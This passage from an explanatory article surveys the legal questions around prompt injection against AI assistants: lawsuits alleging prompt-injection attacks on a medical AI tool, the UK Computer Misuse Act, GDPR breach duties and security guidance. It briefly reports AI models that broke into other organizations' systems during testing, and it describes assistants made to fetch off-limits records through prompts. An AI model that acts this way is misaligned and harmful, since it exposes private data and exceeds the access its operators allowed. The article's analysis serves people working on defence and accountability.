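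A lawsuit over prompting itself might have clarified the law more. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI tool, accused its competitor Pathway of dozens of prompt injection attacks and of impersonating a medical provider to get access (Bloomberg Law, *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets*, 2025). It dropped that suit after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled a second suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Doximity, the defendant in a third suit, asked the judge in September 2025 to dismiss it (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*). A ruling in that case might depend on false identities or trade secrets and leave the legal status of persuasive prompts undecided.

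Unauthorized access can occur without any person intending it. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) describes models that broke into other organizations' systems while AI companies were testing them. Some legal experts think prosecutors would struggle without evidence that someone designed the models to do this. Lawsuits over inadequate safeguards are still possible because they need not depend on criminal intent.

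### The Computer Misuse Act in the UK

Consent matters more under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right.

In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the case of an American Express analyst who could open any customer's account from her computer. The judges held that her access was unauthorized when she opened accounts the company hadn't assigned to her. By the same reasoning, a northern employee who knows that southern records are off limits probably commits an offense by getting the assistant to fetch one, even if the service account can open it. The employee doesn't commit the offense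 if they sincerely believe the access is allowed.

The words "causing a computer to perform any function" also seem broad enough to cover an outsider whose email makes an assistant search for private files. But British courts do not appear to have ruled on either form of prompt injection, so both conclusions are interpretations of the Act, not settled law.

The same breadth worries security researchers, who may break the law while looking for flaws in good faith. Members of Parliament raised the problem in a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May 2026, the government announced that it would amend the Act through a National Security Bill, which the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called a turning point. But The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported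 that, according to people briefed on the plans, the proposed defense was too narrow to help most researchers. Until the law clearly protects them, researchers need the system owner's permission before they test an assistant.

### What operators owe the people in their records

Data-protection law applies to the operator whether or not anyone has committed a crime. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires organizations to secure personal data in proportion to the risk, collect no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. These limits on collection and retention also apply to the assistant's logs. Unauthorized access within a company can be a breach, so an assistant may cause one by showing an employee details of a colleague's medical leave.

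The organization must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. US states have their own rules. In the Instagram case, according to the Maine listing, Meta notified users on June 19, which was 19 days after it discovered the breach and 63 days after the breach began.

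Deadlines of this kind run from discovery, so better monitoring can make them fall earlier. The duty to secure the data applies even before anyone notices a breach, so monitoring less closely would not remove it. The operator also depends on its vendor to report faults the operator can't see, such as the one that let Copilot summarize labeled emails (CW1226324). Their contract should therefore specify how quickly the vendor must report such faults and which records it will provide.

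Official guidance on AI agents is more specific than these laws but usually not binding. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, matches his advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI. He wants developers to learn about prompt injection, but he most emphasizes using ordinary program code to limit what the system can do.

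Guidance like this could still matter in court. Khanna argues that companies deploying agents should have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers from SQL injection. The case is a limited precedent because it was settled and concerned what Guess had told customers about its security, but it suggests how a regulator might treat a well-known flaw. A company that lets an assistant read emails from strangers and send out customer records with no other check would find it hard to argue that it had not been warned.
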